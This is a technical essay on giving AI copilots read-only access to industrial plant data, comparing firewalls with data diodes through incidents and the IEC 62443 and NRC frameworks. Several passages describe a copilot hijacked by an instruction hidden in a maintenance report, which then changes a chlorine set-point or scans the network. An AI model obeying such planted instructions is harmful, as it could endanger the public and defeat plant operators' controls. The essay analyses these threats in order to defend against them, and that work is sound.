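The copilot can query any live or past value that its account may read. AVEVA's *Enhancing Maintenance with model content protocol (MCP) for PI Server* describes how Mitsubishi Heavy Industries built such a connection for the gas turbines it monitors around the world. Language models can use it to look up measurements and recorded events. AVEVA plans its own version. Afshari (2026) presented it in *Roadmap insights for AVEVA PI System and AVEVA PI Data Infrastructure*, along with a server that connects the historian to a customer's chosen language model.

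If the firewalls work as intended, the copilot can't send anything to a PLC, and a flood of queries slows down only the replica. But the replica is an ordinary database, so the copilot may well be able to change it. AVEVA's *Read-only mode* describes DisableWrites, a setting that is off by default and, when turned on, stops all changes through the historian's web interface.

With DisableWrites off, the permissions on each tag determine who can write to it. In AVEVA's example, everyone in an engineering team's Windows group can read and write a tag's data. If a copilot logs in as the engineer asking the question, it can write wherever that engineer can. Turning DisableWrites on would prevent this without stopping the replication in the example, which uses port 5450 instead of the web interface. However, AVEVA's OPC UA server would still let clients write current values. Because a wrong value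 could mislead other users of the replica, it is safer to remove write permission from every account except the one that delivers the plant's data.

Controlling what the copilot can read is harder. Giving it its own account makes it easy to keep that account read-only and to find its actions in the audit trail. However, anyone who can use the copilot can then ask about every tag its account can read, including tags that their own account can't. The model can be prompted not to reveal those tags, but it may reveal them anyway. If the copilot instead logs in as each user, it can read only what that user can, but it also inherits the user's write permissions. Afshari's slides advertise access to all of the PI System's data, which is more than most copilots need. The simplest way to protect a sensitive tag, such as the stock level in the chlorine store, is not to copy it to the replica.

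Even minor permissions can matter, such as letting a copilot attach notes to measurements. *AVEVA PI Web API*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA about a flaw in the web interface, recommends that owners check who has permission to annotate data and that users not open annotation attachments in the browser interface. With a flaw like this one, an attachment added by a copilot could affect the next person who opens it.

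### Why an outbound connection carries data inward

A firewall rule that allows only outbound connections controls which side can start a connection, but once the plant has started one, both ends can send data. The firewall has to let the replies in because TCP can't complete its handshake without them.

Most of these replies are acknowledgements, but some change how software in the plant behaves. When a PI broker is overloaded, it returns a "busy" status, and the connector in the plant slows down and may start storing data on disk. Someone who controls the broker can therefore affect a program in the control network without breaking any firewall rule. The connector and the broker also exchange certificates during setup, according to AVEVA's *Firewall configuration*, so the plant side has to process a file from the DMZ.

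Settings can arrive the same way. A program called PI Data Collection Manager can manage AVEVA's PI Connectors centrally, and AVEVA's *Learn how to position with PI Data Collection Manager* compares two places to put it. Both leave a route from the DMZ into the plant. If the manager is in the DMZ, the plant-side firewall needs no inbound opening, because each connector opens a connection to the manager and receives administrative messages over it. But anyone who takes over the manager could reconfigure software inside the control network, which AVEVA acknowledges may concern some customers. If the manager is in the control network, a relay in the DMZ has to connect inward to it on port 5672.

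Cloud services can also deliver data to a plant over connections that the plant opens. AVEVA's *CONNECT to PI Agent* describes software that fetches data from the cloud, such as the results of an analysis, and writes it to a historian on site. This is a convenient way to show operators a forecast. But if the agent writes to the plant historian, the plant's AI access is no longer read-only, even if every connection is outbound.

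Attackers can also use outbound connections to reach machines inside a network. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, from one of Poland's national incident response teams, describes an intruder who ran a program on a workstation inside a heat and power company. The program connected out to the intruder's server, which could then send traffic through the program to other machines on the internal network. Allowing only outbound connections is therefore not enough, and a good rule also names the destination. A rule that lets plant machines connect only to the replica, on one port, would block this program.

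Even with a strict rule, an attacker who controls the replica can send malformed replies to the replication software. If that software has a suitable flaw, the attacker can run code on the plant historian's computer, and a Modbus PLC accepts commands from any machine that can reach it. The attack is easier if the plant uses the read-write version of AVEVA's collection software. According to AVEVA's *Overview of Read-Only and Read-Write interfaces*, this version supports "output points", tags whose values the software writes to the equipment. Changing a number in the plant historian could then change a set-point. AVEVA strongly recommends the read-only version, which has no functions for writing to the equipment. For plants that need output points, it recommends a list of permitted ones.

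### Three arrangements compared

A diode can replace the plant-side firewall while the replica stays in the DMZ. OPSWAT sells one-way links, and its *How to setup Firewall Rules for PI Database Replication & PI-to-PI Transfers?* describes a setup in which the equipment on each side connects to that side's PI historian on port 5450. Alternatively, the gateway's outside server can send the data straight to a cloud service.

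| Arrangement | What can enter the plant over the link | What must fail before a command reaches a controller |
|---|---|---|
| Firewalls on both sides of the DMZ | Replies on connections that the plant opened | The copilot's limits, then the security of a server in the DMZ, then the plant-side firewall or the replication software |
| Diode between plant and DMZ | Nothing | The hardware itself, or the plant's control over its other inward routes |
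| Diode feeding a cloud service | Nothing | The hardware itself, or the plant's control over its other inward routes |

The two diode arrangements protect the controllers equally well but differ in where they store the copied data. If the replica is in the DMZ, staff can still use it when the internet connection fails, and the plant decides who can query it. With a cloud service, the plant has one fewer server to maintain, but the copy is outside its own network and depends on the provider's security. The gateway's outside server then also needs its own firewall because it communicates over the internet.

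An attacker has to get through every layer of the firewalled design. Suppose, for illustration, that the business-side firewall, the DMZ servers and the plant-side firewall each have a 5% chance of failing to stop an attacker in a given year. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail in the same year is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If the same administrator password opens both firewalls, they count as one layer, and the probability rises twentyfold to 0.05², or 1 in 400. Two firewalls with the same passwords are therefore much less useful than two with separate passwords, though both designs look the same on a network diagram.

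Middleton lists the diode's drawbacks as cost, proprietary software, unreliable delivery and the need to maintain a second system. A replica behind a firewall is also a second system to maintain, so that drawback applies only when the alternative is giving users direct access. Error correction largely deals with the unreliable delivery.

### Triton and the Polish attacks

In August 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical refinery, according to MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022). Safety controllers can halt a process when it becomes dangerous. In Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known*, Gutmanis, whose team responded to the incident, says the worst case was a release of toxic hydrogen sulfide gas.

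Gutmanis says that the refinery "on paper had a secure architecture", but that its DMZ was poorly configured and had insecure firewall settings. The attackers took over the DMZ and moved from there to the control network. The responders also found remote desktop sessions from the business network to the plant's engineering workstations, which a strict two-firewall design should have prevented. A diode in place of the plant-side firewall would have blocked this route. It would also have blocked any legitimate remote desktop sessions, so the refinery would have had to give up remote access or provide it by a separate route.

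The Polish attacks of 29 December 2025 affected many more sites. At least 30 wind and solar farms lost contact with their grid operators but continued to generate electricity. Each had a device that served as both its firewall and its entry point for remote access. CERT Polska found that all of these devices accepted logins from the internet with only a password. It also notes that reusing passwords across sites is common in the industry. Many farms had divided their internal networks into segments, but this gave little protection because the attacker had administrator rights on the device that kept the segments apart.

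The same attacker had spent months inside the network of the company that runs a large heat and power plant with nearly half a million customers. The attacker also got in there through a remote access portal that required only a password, then copied the company's user directory and added a firewall rule that allowed any protocol from any address to one device. The rule had logging turned off and a name that imitated an existing entry. Security software on the company's computers stopped the attacker's data-wiping program after it had started on more than 100 machines.

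An outbound-only firewall policy alone could not have remained in force through that intrusion, because anyone who can edit the firewall's rules can remove the restriction. Changing the settings on a data diode's servers would not remove its one-way restriction.

A smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, provides evidence for both sides. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the attacker tried twice, three days apart, to log in to the plant's firewall and failed both times. But the attacker had already got in through a controller with a built-in cellular modem, which the plant used to communicate with the grid operator over a private mobile network. The attacker had scanned that network from a router at a hacked wind farm, found the controller and logged in with its default password.

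The controller could reach the plant's SCADA systems and industrial equipment. After a week of exploring, the attacker stopped several PLCs and locked them with a password, according to plant staff. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. The operators reset the PLCs and reloaded their programs from backups, and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

The plant's firewall held, but a diode on its historian link would have made no difference, because the attacker never used that link. For such private networks, CERT Polska recommends stopping the connected devices from reaching each other, treating the network as untrusted, permitting only the necessary connections, and changing default passwords. These are all measures for a link that stays two-way. A diode on the cellular link could have kept the attacker out if the grid operator needed only readings from the plant,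 but it would also have blocked any instructions the operator needed to send.

### Software flaws that AI can find

Language models can now find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. This weakens the case for firewalls, but not for hard enforcement, because a firewall's protection depends partly on how much skill and time an attacker needs to get through it. In the invented example, if each layer's chance of failing rises from 5% to 20%, the chance that all three fail rises 64-fold, from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 125.

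The concern is greater when the system outside is a capable model. If an attacker uses an instruction hidden in a document to hijack a copilot that can run code, they can also use the copilot to look for weaknesses in the replica and the firewalls.

The Polish attacks don't provide much evidence for this. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote one function in a data-wiping program that the attacker used at a manufacturing company. The function was meant to save time by overwriting only part of each file, but it was slower than overwriting everything. At the energy sites, the attacker relied heavily on default passwords and logins without two-factor authentication, which can be exploited without AI.

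Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, and firewall vendors may fix many before anyone exploits them. But plants are slow to install fixes. Most of the affected wind and solar farms used a Hitachi controller with an optional check that rejects altered firmware. None of the farms whose controllers supported the check had turned it on. Even if they had, an attacker could have bypassed it through a flaw that Hitachi fixed in version 13.7.7, because all the farms ran older versions. If AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use, plants that update once a year will be exposed for longer.

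### When firewalls are enough

The incidents are only limited evidence against firewalls, because none involved a plant-side firewall that allowed only outbound connections to one replica. The wind farms and the large heat and power company had configured their firewalls to let remote users in, and the refinery's settings were insecure. Blocking all connections from the DMZ, requiring a second check for administrators and keeping separate passwords for each network would have closed the routes these attackers used through the firewalls.

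Such a plant also keeps the advantages of a two-way link, including standard software and automatic recovery after outages. This is probably a reasonable choice for many plants, especially where operators can run the equipment by hand and a wrong command would cause a short interruption rather than an injury. The smaller Polish plant was running again quickly because its staff had backups and knew how to use them.

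The firewalls have to stay well run for years. The refinery's design was also sound on paper. A plant that relies on firewalls should regularly test them from the attacker's position. Nothing in the control network should accept a connection from a laptop in the DMZ. The plant historian should be able to reach only one outside address, the replica's. The firewall's management page should be unreachable from both the DMZ and the business network. If nobody at the plant has the time or skill to repeat these tests after every change, a diode is the better choice, because its data flow stays one-way even if it is neglected.

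The argument for a diode is strong where a false command could release toxic gas or poison a town's water. Even excellent staff could miss a flaw that lets an attacker in. But a plant that still has a cellular modem with a default password should change the password before installing a diode. The change costs almost nothing, and it would have closed the route that the attacker used to stop the turbine.

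## Placing AI in the zones and conduits of IEC 62443

A plant's owner has to decide which machines belong on each side of the link before choosing between a diode and a pair of firewalls. IEC 62443, a series of standards for securing industrial control systems, has a procedure for deciding this and a scale for how strong the separation should be. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the series, and ISA, a society of automation engineers, publishes its own editions. Part 3-2 contains the procedure, part 3-3 contains the technical requirements for a whole control system, and part 4-2 contains the requirements for single components.

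The series divides a plant into zones, groups of assets with the same security requirements. In its edition of part 3-2, ISA (2020) defines a conduit as a logical grouping of communication channels that share security requirements and connect two or more zones. One conduit can therefore contain several cables or protocols. A diode on the historian link makes the whole conduit one-way only if no other channel in it, including any connection staff use to manage the servers, carries data inward.

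### From inventory to approval

ISA warns that there is "no simple recipe" for securing a control system, because threats and owners' tolerance for risk differ from plant to plant. Part 3-2 therefore prescribes seven steps but leaves most of the decisions to the owner.

The owner first defines the system under consideration by listing every device and program the automation needs, drawing a perimeter around them and identifying every access point. At the water treatment works, the list includes the PLCs, the SCADA server, the operator screens, the engineering workstations and both historians. The access points include the historian link, a contractor's remote connection, USB ports and any cellular modems at remote pumping stations. A careful inventory would have given the smaller Polish plant a chance to notice its modem with the default password.

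The owner then carries out an initial risk assessment, which estimates the worst that could happen if someone interfered with the system or disabled it. For a hazardous process, the owner can take the worst case from existing safety studies. At the works, the worst case is a dangerous dose of chlorine in the town's water, or no chlorine at all. An owner with an older assessment may reuse it after checking that it still applies. A new copilot is a good reason to check, since it may add an access point.

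The owner then partitions the system into zones and conduits. The owner can group assets by criticality, function, location, access needs or responsible department. Control equipment and business systems must be in separate zones. Safety-related equipment gets its own zone, or if that is impossible, the owner treats the whole shared zone as safety-related. Part 3-2 also recommends separate zones for wireless devices, for devices that connect only temporarily, and for devices that connect over external networks.

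The works ends up with these zones:

- a control zone, with the PLCs, SCADA server, operator screens, engineering workstations and plant historian
- a safety zone, with an independent controller that shuts off the chlorine supply if gas leaks
- a zone for maintenance laptops
- the DMZ, with the replica historian
- the business network

A copilot in the cloud connects over an external network, so it gets a separate zone almost automatically. The categories are less helpful for a copilot on a server in the plant. They don't distinguish it from any other server, although anyone who can get it to read a document may be able to influence what it does.

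In the fourth step, the owner compares the initial risk with the tolerable risk. If the initial risk is low enough, the owner can skip the detailed assessment. No water company could tolerate the risk of poisoning a town, so the works has to carry out the detailed assessment.

For each zone and conduit, the assessors list the threats and vulnerabilities, then estimate the impact and likelihood of each threat as if the plant had no countermeasures. They then set a target security level. After that, they take the existing countermeasures into account, recalculate the risk and add measures if it is still too high. This order prevents an owner from choosing a low target because a firewall is already in place.

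Suppose the works scores impact and likelihood from 1 to 5, multiplies them to get the risk, and tolerates a risk of up to 5. One threat is that an attacker hides an instruction in a maintenance report, and the copilot follows it and changes the chlorine set-point. The impact is 5 and the likelihood without countermeasures is 4, so the risk is 20. With two firewalls and a read-only account, the assessors lower the likelihood to 2, but the risk of 10 is still too high. With a diode, they lower the likelihood to 1, which brings the risk down to a tolerable 5.

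These scores are invented, and real ones also depend heavily on judgement. A more optimistic assessor might also give the firewalls a likelihood of 1. The matrix would then show no difference between a firewall that nobody has breached yet and hardware that can't carry the command.

In the sixth step, the owner writes a cybersecurity requirements specification. It describes the system and its surroundings, the expected threats, the tolerable risk and any legal requirements. It also includes a drawing that assigns every asset to a zone or conduit, including any copilot installed as a trial.

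Finally, the managers responsible for the process approve the results after reviewing them. The specialists who carry out an assessment usually have no authority to accept a risk for the company, and neither does the data team that wants the copilot. At many companies, that team probably doesn't report to the people who run the plant.

### Target, capability and achieved levels

The security levels run from 1 to 4 and describe how strong an attacker a zone or conduit should withstand. Each level has a set of technical requirements in seven categories: checking who or what is connecting, limiting what each user may do, protecting the system from tampering, keeping data secret, restricting data flow, responding to incidents in time, and keeping the system available. Restricted data flow is the category that matters most for a link to an AI system. Its requirements, SR 5.1 to SR 5.4 in part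 3-3, build up as follows:

| Level | Attacker | What restricted data flow adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who misuses the system casually or by accident | Logical separation of control networks from other networks; monitoring and control of traffic at zone boundaries; separation of applications by criticality; no incoming personal messages, such as email |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources and general skills | Physical separation of those networks, and of critical control networks from the rest; deny by default |
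| 3 | A deliberate attacker with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of control systems | Network services that work without outside networks; island mode; fail close; no personal messages in either direction |
| 4 | A highly motivated attacker with sophisticated means, extensive resources and knowledge of control systems | Logical and physical isolation of critical control networks from other control networks |

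Deny by default means the boundary blocks all traffic except what the owner has specifically allowed. In island mode, the plant cuts all communication across its boundary and keeps running. Fail close means the boundary device can block all traffic if it breaks, as long as this doesn't interfere with safety functions.

The target security level is what the owner wants for a zone or conduit, the capability level is what a product or system can provide when properly configured, and the achieved level is what the plant actually has. ISA explains that owners choose countermeasures by matching the targets from part 3-2 with the capabilities in part 3-3. If the works sets a target of 3 for its historian link and buys a firewall with a capability of 3, the achieved level may still fall below 1 if an intruder adds a rule that allows all traffic, as one did at the large Polish heat and power company.

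An owner can set one number for a zone or a separate number for each category. Chlorine readings are not very secret, so the works might give its control zone the following target, in the order of the seven categories above:

$$\text{SL-T}_{\text{control}} = (3, 3, 3, 1, 3, 3, 3)$$

The security levels rank attackers partly by their skill, and language models make that skill easier to obtain. Someone who has never seen a PLC can ask a capable model to explain the manual and write the Modbus requests. An owner who chose level 2 because few local attackers understand control systems should probably reconsider.

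### One-way hardware is optional at every level

No security level in part 3-3 requires a diode or a unidirectional gateway. The guidance on zone boundaries lists unidirectional gateways as suitable devices, along with proxies, routers, firewalls, guards and encrypted tunnels. The guidance on denial-of-service attacks mentions allowing only outbound traffic as one option.

The requirement for physical separation at level 2 probably means that the networks need their own switches and cables but may still connect at a controlled point, such as an ordinary firewall. The requirement to control traffic at zone boundaries still applies at levels 2, 3 and 4, and it would be pointless if physical separation ruled out any connection.

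Level 4 has the strictest wording, since it requires physical isolation. However, this isolation is between critical control networks and other control networks, and the requirement doesn't specify a device. An assessor could reasonably decide that a firewall doesn't physically isolate the networks. A stricter assessor could also object to a diode, because it still connects them.

A diode makes some of the level 3 requirements easier to meet. Nothing can come in over the link, whatever fails on the outside, whereas the owner of a firewall has to test that it fails closed. Island mode also requires the plant to stop sending data out, so somebody still has to switch off the sender or unplug the fibre.

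The requirement for independent network services also reduces the extra work of installing a diode. A plant behind a diode can't check passwords or get the time from servers on the business network, so it needs its own directory and time server. A plant with a target of 3 needs these anyway. Such a plant must also be able to run without a cloud copilot, because switching to island mode cuts the copilot off from new data. Operators used to having the copilot explain their alarms should practise working without it.

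A well-designed firewall and a diode can both have a capability level of 3 for restricted data flow, so a supplier can't tell from the level alone which one the plant operator wants. An operator that wants the restriction enforced in hardware has to say so in the requirements specification. It could require that no signal can travel from the DMZ to the control zone over the historian conduit, whatever software runs at either end. An inspector can check this by looking at the hardware.

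### A copilot in the cloud, the DMZ or the control zone

Suppose the works has a data diode between its control zone and the DMZ, and its staff want a copilot to answer questions about chlorine dosing. The copilot could run in the cloud, on a server in the DMZ, or on a server in the control zone. The target security levels here are illustrative.

| Position | Zone | Conduits | Target for the zone | Does the diode keep the copilot from the PLCs? |
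|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | An external zone that the provider partly manages | Internet connections to the replica and to users | 2 | Yes |
| DMZ | A separate zone beside the replica | Connections to the replica and to users on the business network | 2 | Yes |
| Control zone | The same zone as the PLCs | None to the PLCs; one for documents and software updates | 3 | No |

The conduit between the control zone and the DMZ has a target security level of 3 in every case, because it protects the PLCs. The conduits to the replica and to users can have a target of 2, because an attacker who uses them can't directly change the dose, though they can still do serious harm by stealing data or corrupting the copilot's advice.

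When the AI runs in the cloud, the plant depends on the provider for much of the security. The provider manages the computers, while the plant manages the accounts and decides which tags to copy. The target security level of 2 applies to the whole zone, so the plant has to check whether the provider meets its share of the requirements and write that share into the contract.

**In the DMZ,** the works can run a downloadable model on its own server, and the plant data stays on site. With a diode, the PLCs are as well protected from this copilot as from one in the cloud. If the works had only firewalls, the DMZ would be riskier than the cloud, since a hijacked copilot there would already be on the network next to the plant-side firewall. A separate zone for the copilot helps in both designs. Its only connection towards the plant's data should be to port 443 on the replica, so that it can't scan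 the DMZ or attack the gateway's outside server.

**In the control zone,** the copilot can read live values with no delay, and the works needs no replica. But the diode does not separate the copilot from the PLCs. To read the dosing PLC, the copilot opens a connection to port 502. The PLC accepts writes on the same connection, so the copilot's server can also send a command that changes the chlorine set-point. The command goes through a switch in the control zone and never reaches the diode at the boundary.

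This arrangement also fails the non-interference test, even if the copilot only ever reads from the PLCs.

An outside attacker doesn't need a network connection to exploit the copilot. It reads manuals and maintenance reports, which staff may bring in on a laptop or a USB stick, and any of them could contain a hidden instruction. Staff also have to bring in model updates. The copilot could also send a wrong value by mistake.

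The problem gets worse if the copilot runs in the control zone but its language model runs in the cloud. The copilot can send a question out through the diode but can't receive the answer, so somebody has to open a two-way connection around the diode. Even if a firewall allows only outbound connections to the model's provider, each answer brings outside data into the control zone, and the copilot may act on it through its access to the PLCs.

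Other requirements in part 3-3 limit the damage without removing the path. From level 2, the control system has to identify and authenticate software as well as people, and limit what each is authorized to do. But a hijacked copilot still has its own valid login, and a plain Modbus PLC doesn't check logins. Level 4 adds the option of requiring two people to approve an action that could seriously affect the process. This would be a good defence if the PLC enforced it, but with plain Modbus the approval can only happen in other software, which a direct request to port 502 bypasses.

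The works can still have a copilot in the control room. Part 3-2 allows an owner to reduce a risk by moving an asset to another zone, which doesn't have to be in another building. The simplest solution is to keep the copilot in the DMZ and give the operators a separate screen for it that isn't connected to the control network. If the copilot needs faster data than the replica provides, the works could install a second diode that feeds it directly from the control zone. The server could then be in the same cabinet as the PLCs without being able to send them messages.

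### NAMUR's second channel

A replica contains only the data the control system already collects. Modern sensors and pump drives often hold much more data that the PLC doesn't need, such as their own temperature or signs of wear. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, says this data is often hard to access through the traditional layers. Its NAMUR Open Architecture, described in recommendation NE 175, sends the data over a second communication channel alongside the control system.

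At the works, sending a pump's vibration readings to an AI model in the usual way could mean changing the PLC program, the SCADA server, the historian and the gateway. Engineers are reluctant to change a working control system for a trial. The second channel carries the readings from the pump's drive to the monitoring system, bypassing the PLC. NAMUR intends this to have no impact on the automation system, which makes the design suitable for existing plants. Suggested uses include monitoring field devices, managing mechanical equipment across several plants and adding new measurements for optimization.

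NAMUR recommendation NE 177, which covers the security of this channel, defines three zones: core process control, monitoring and optimization on site, and monitoring and optimization off site (NAMUR, *NE 177 is newly published*, 2021). These correspond closely to the three possible places for the copilot. A copilot that only gives advice would belong in one of the two monitoring zones, in the DMZ or in the cloud.

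In NE 177, a security gateway connects core process control to the monitoring zones, and data must flow through it in only one direction. This requirement goes further than IEC 62443, which leaves the direction of flow to the owner. But the requirement is functional, and software can meet it too, so a buyer who wants one-way flow enforced in hardware should check which component of a particular gateway blocks the return path. NE 177 also has two protection profiles, BASIC and EXTENDED, which apply to both the automation system and the gateway. They follow part 3-3 of IEC 62443 and reach different security levels.

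The claim of "no impact" also depends on how the gateway gets its data. The second channel doesn't affect a pump drive that sends its readings unprompted through a spare output, but a gateway that has to request the readings affects the drive like any other client polling it. The part of the gateway that collects the data therefore belongs in the control zone, with the same target security level as the PLCs, and the one-way link should come after it.

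NAMUR covers requests in the other direction separately, in NE 178.

### Cloud services and devices that skip the layers

The zones at the works follow the Purdue levels fairly closely, but newer equipment often doesn't fit this pattern. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, points out that a small temperature or vibration sensor can now connect directly to the cloud, bypassing all the higher levels.

The Purdue model sorts equipment by function, which worked reasonably well for security while each device had one job at one level. Now a single device can do jobs from several levels, and some of a plant's functions may run in the cloud. IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025), a guidance document numbered part 1-6, discusses this problem at length.

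IEC gives the example of PLC add-on modules with their own network ports. Some can send data straight to a business database, and others use OPC UA or MQTT to reach cloud services. These connections bypass the historian, and many of the products don't appear to reflect the security requirements in part 4-2.

In a plant with a diode, a vibration sensor with its own radio, clamped to the outside of a pump, has no connection to the PLC. An attacker who takes it over can falsify the vibration readings but can't stop the pump. Such a sensor may be the cheapest way to give an AI model that measurement. A PLC module with an MQTT connection to the cloud, however, is a two-way link that ends inside the controller's rack. It bypasses the diode, so the plant would have to remove it or put a one-way link on it too.

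Virtual machines cause a different problem. IEC describes a single computer that runs several virtual components, from input and output devices up to supervisory software. The conduits between these components exist only in software, so there is no cable on which to install a diode. If the works ran its copilot on the same computer as its SCADA server, only the software that isolates virtual machines would separate the two.

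IEC keeps zones and conduits but applies them to functions as well as physical equipment. A device with several functions may need a zone of its own, and a conduit can be virtual. The document also defines a role for the cloud provider, while the owner remains responsible for deciding what risk is acceptable. In its example, the owner lists the properties a cloud service must have, such as availability and integrity, and trusts a service only after verifying that it has them.

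This makes the standard usable for plants that no longer have clear layers, but it is less helpful for keeping AI access read-only. The trusted cloud in the example does supervisory and control work, so it has to be able to send data into the plant, and the owner relies on checks of the software and the provider. An AI model that only forecasts chlorine demand doesn't need this trust, so the works can treat the model's cloud service as untrusted and send it data through a diode.

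IEC also discusses zero trust, which requires authentication and authorization for every access request, even from inside the network. Zero trust would add a useful layer of defence inside the control zone, where a diode gives no protection. A hijacked copilot would pass authentication, but narrow permissions or a check for unusual behaviour could still stop it. IEC presents zero trust as an addition to existing defences and says its place in industrial automation is not yet clear.

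Some of these answers may change soon. IEC automatically withdraws documents of Part 1-6's type after four years, and the committee is using Part 1-6 to prepare revisions of the main standards. ELOT's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft European amendment from the Greek standards body, would modify the component requirements for network segmentation and zone boundary protection. A contract that asks only for "compliance with IEC 62443" is therefore too vague, and the works should specify the part, the edition and the target level for each zone and conduit.

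## One-way links at nuclear power plants

IEC 62443 leaves one-way hardware optional at every security level. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's nuclear plants, gives more definite guidance. It recommends that data flow only outward from the most protected systems and prefers hardware that enforces this direction.

One-way links could have changed the outcome of two accidents in the 2000s. In both, something on a business network disrupted a plant network, although nobody was trying to attack the plant.

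### Davis-Besse and Hatch

On 25 January 2003, the Slammer worm, a program that copies itself from server to server, reached the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The owner's corporate firewall blocked the port that the worm used. But according to the NRC's *Potential Vulnerability of Plant Computer Network to Worm Infection* (2003), a consultant's company had its own line into the corporate network that bypassed the firewall. The worm spread from the consultant's infected server to the corporate network, and from there to the plant network.

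Its traffic overloaded the plant network. At about 4:50 p.m. the operators lost the display that summarizes the reactor's key safety measurements, and about 20 minutes later they lost the plant process computer. They had neither for about four and a half hours. The control and protection systems kept working, and the reactor was already shut down (NRC, 2003). OODA Loop (2003) quoted the NRC as saying that its regulations already required safety-related systems to be isolated or have "send-only communication". The two monitoring systems that failed evidently lacked this protection.

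A one-way link from the plant network to the corporate network would have kept the worm out of the plant, though not out of the corporate network. A firewall in the same place could also have stopped it, and Davis-Besse installed one afterwards. But the firewall would have had to block the port the worm used. The plant's computer engineers didn't know that Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months earlier, so they might not have known which port to block either.

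The direction of the link matters because a diode pointing into the plant could have let Slammer through. The worm fitted into a single 376-byte packet and needed no reply.

The accident at the Hatch plant in Georgia on 7 March 2008 has more in common with an AI project. *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008) describes a computer on the business network that monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems. An engineer installed a software update that synchronized data between the two systems. When the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system. The safety systems registered the missing data as a drop in the water that cools the fuel and shut down Unit 2 for 48 hours.

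The company's technicians knew computers on the two networks could communicate in both directions. A spokeswoman said they had found this while looking for vulnerabilities but had not yet fixed it. The engineer who installed the update didn't know it would affect the control system.

With a one-way link, the same update could not have synchronized the two computers, and the reactor would have kept running. A firewall would have helped only if its rules blocked that exchange, which might have looked like normal traffic between computers that exchanged data every day. A read-only account on the control system would probably have worked too, if the software supported one.

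Hatch's engineers later removed every network connection between the affected servers. This also prevents the accident, but it cuts off the monitoring data that a one-way link would have kept available. An AI model on the business network would be in the same position as the Hatch computer. Its owner may update it often, and each update is another chance for this kind of mistake.

### From security orders to a federal rule

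The NRC had warned plants about connections like the consultant's line almost a year before Slammer. *Cybersecurity Audits Alongside a Digital Instrumentation and Controls Licensing Review* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) traces the present rules to orders the NRC issued in 2002 and 2003, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. At Davis-Besse, the IT staff dealt with the 2002 order but didn't tell the plant's computer engineers what they had done.

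The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body, wrote the first industry guidance in 2005, and plants agreed to follow it voluntarily by 2008. The NRC made cybersecurity a legal requirement in 2009 through a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, 10 CFR 73.54.

It requires a plant to provide "high assurance" that it has adequately protected its digital systems against cyberattacks. The systems in question are those that serve:

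- safety-related and important-to-safety functions
- security functions
- emergency preparedness, including communications with people off site
- support systems whose failure would harm any of these functions

The plant has to identify these systems, protect them with several layers of defence, and be able to detect, respond to and recover from attacks. It also has to evaluate any change to a protected system before making it, which would normally include connecting the system to an AI model.

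The rule does not mention network levels, firewalls, diodes or one-way links, so a plant could in principle comply with a two-way design if the NRC accepted its reasons. The NRC's commissioners treat "high assurance" as equivalent to "reasonable assurance", the standard in much of the agency's other work, so the term sounds stricter than it is.

The rule is meant to protect the public from radiation. In 2010 the commissioners decided that it also covers equipment outside the reactor systems, such as parts of the steam and turbine plant, if it has a connection to radiological health and safety. But the NRC's *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) limits what counts as harm in a footnote. If a compromised support system makes a safety system shut the plant down properly, and no radiological sabotage results, the NRC doesn't consider this an adverse impact.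 A repeat of the Hatch shutdown might therefore fall outside the definition. The owner would still have a financial reason to install one-way hardware, since a shutdown like that means two days of lost electricity sales.

### Five defensive levels

Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes in detail one way to comply with the rule. The NRC issued the first version as *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010) and Revision 1 as *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023). The NRC's public draft of that revision, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), sets out a network with five nested levels. They correspond roughly to the physical areas of a plant, which have stricter access controls closer to the reactor.

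The draft specifies which systems belong at level 4. The examples for the other levels are illustrative.

| Level | Corresponding physical area | Example systems | Data flow to the next level down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Vital area | Reactor protection, security systems, their support systems | Outward only |
| 3 | Protected area | Plant historian, diagnostic servers | Outward only |
| 2 | Owner-controlled area | Replica historian, site office network | Through a device that enforces the security policy, such as a firewall |
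| 1 | Corporate area | Fleet monitoring centre | Through a device that enforces the security policy, such as a firewall |
| 0 | Public area | Internet, cloud services | None |

The NRC's level numbers are easy to confuse with those in other schemes. Level 4 is the most protected part of the plant in the NRC's scheme, but it is the business network in the Purdue model. In IEC 62443, security level 4 describes the strength of an attacker. A supplier who promises "a level 4 connection" to a nuclear plant should explain which scale they are using.

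A system's most important function determines its level. If one server both records pump temperatures and supports a safety function, the whole server belongs at level 4. Analytics software installed on that server would need the same protection as the reactor's safety systems, so a plant has a good reason to keep such software off its protected servers.

The draft's list for level 4 omits emergency preparedness, although the rule covers it. The likely reason is that emergency staff have to exchange messages with people outside the plant, which they could not do across a boundary that only lets data out.

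For one-way flow, the NRC prefers a link that doesn't depend on software, with a transmitter at the more secure level and a receiver at the less secure one. A data diode fits this description. Although the NRC only "prefers" hardware, a firewall that allows only outbound connections doesn't make the flow one-way, because replies still come back through it.

A plant can also leave a device without any digital connection. The draft suggests analogue links at strategic points as one way to do this. A wire whose voltage represents a pump's temperature can carry that reading to an outside computer, but it can't carry software.

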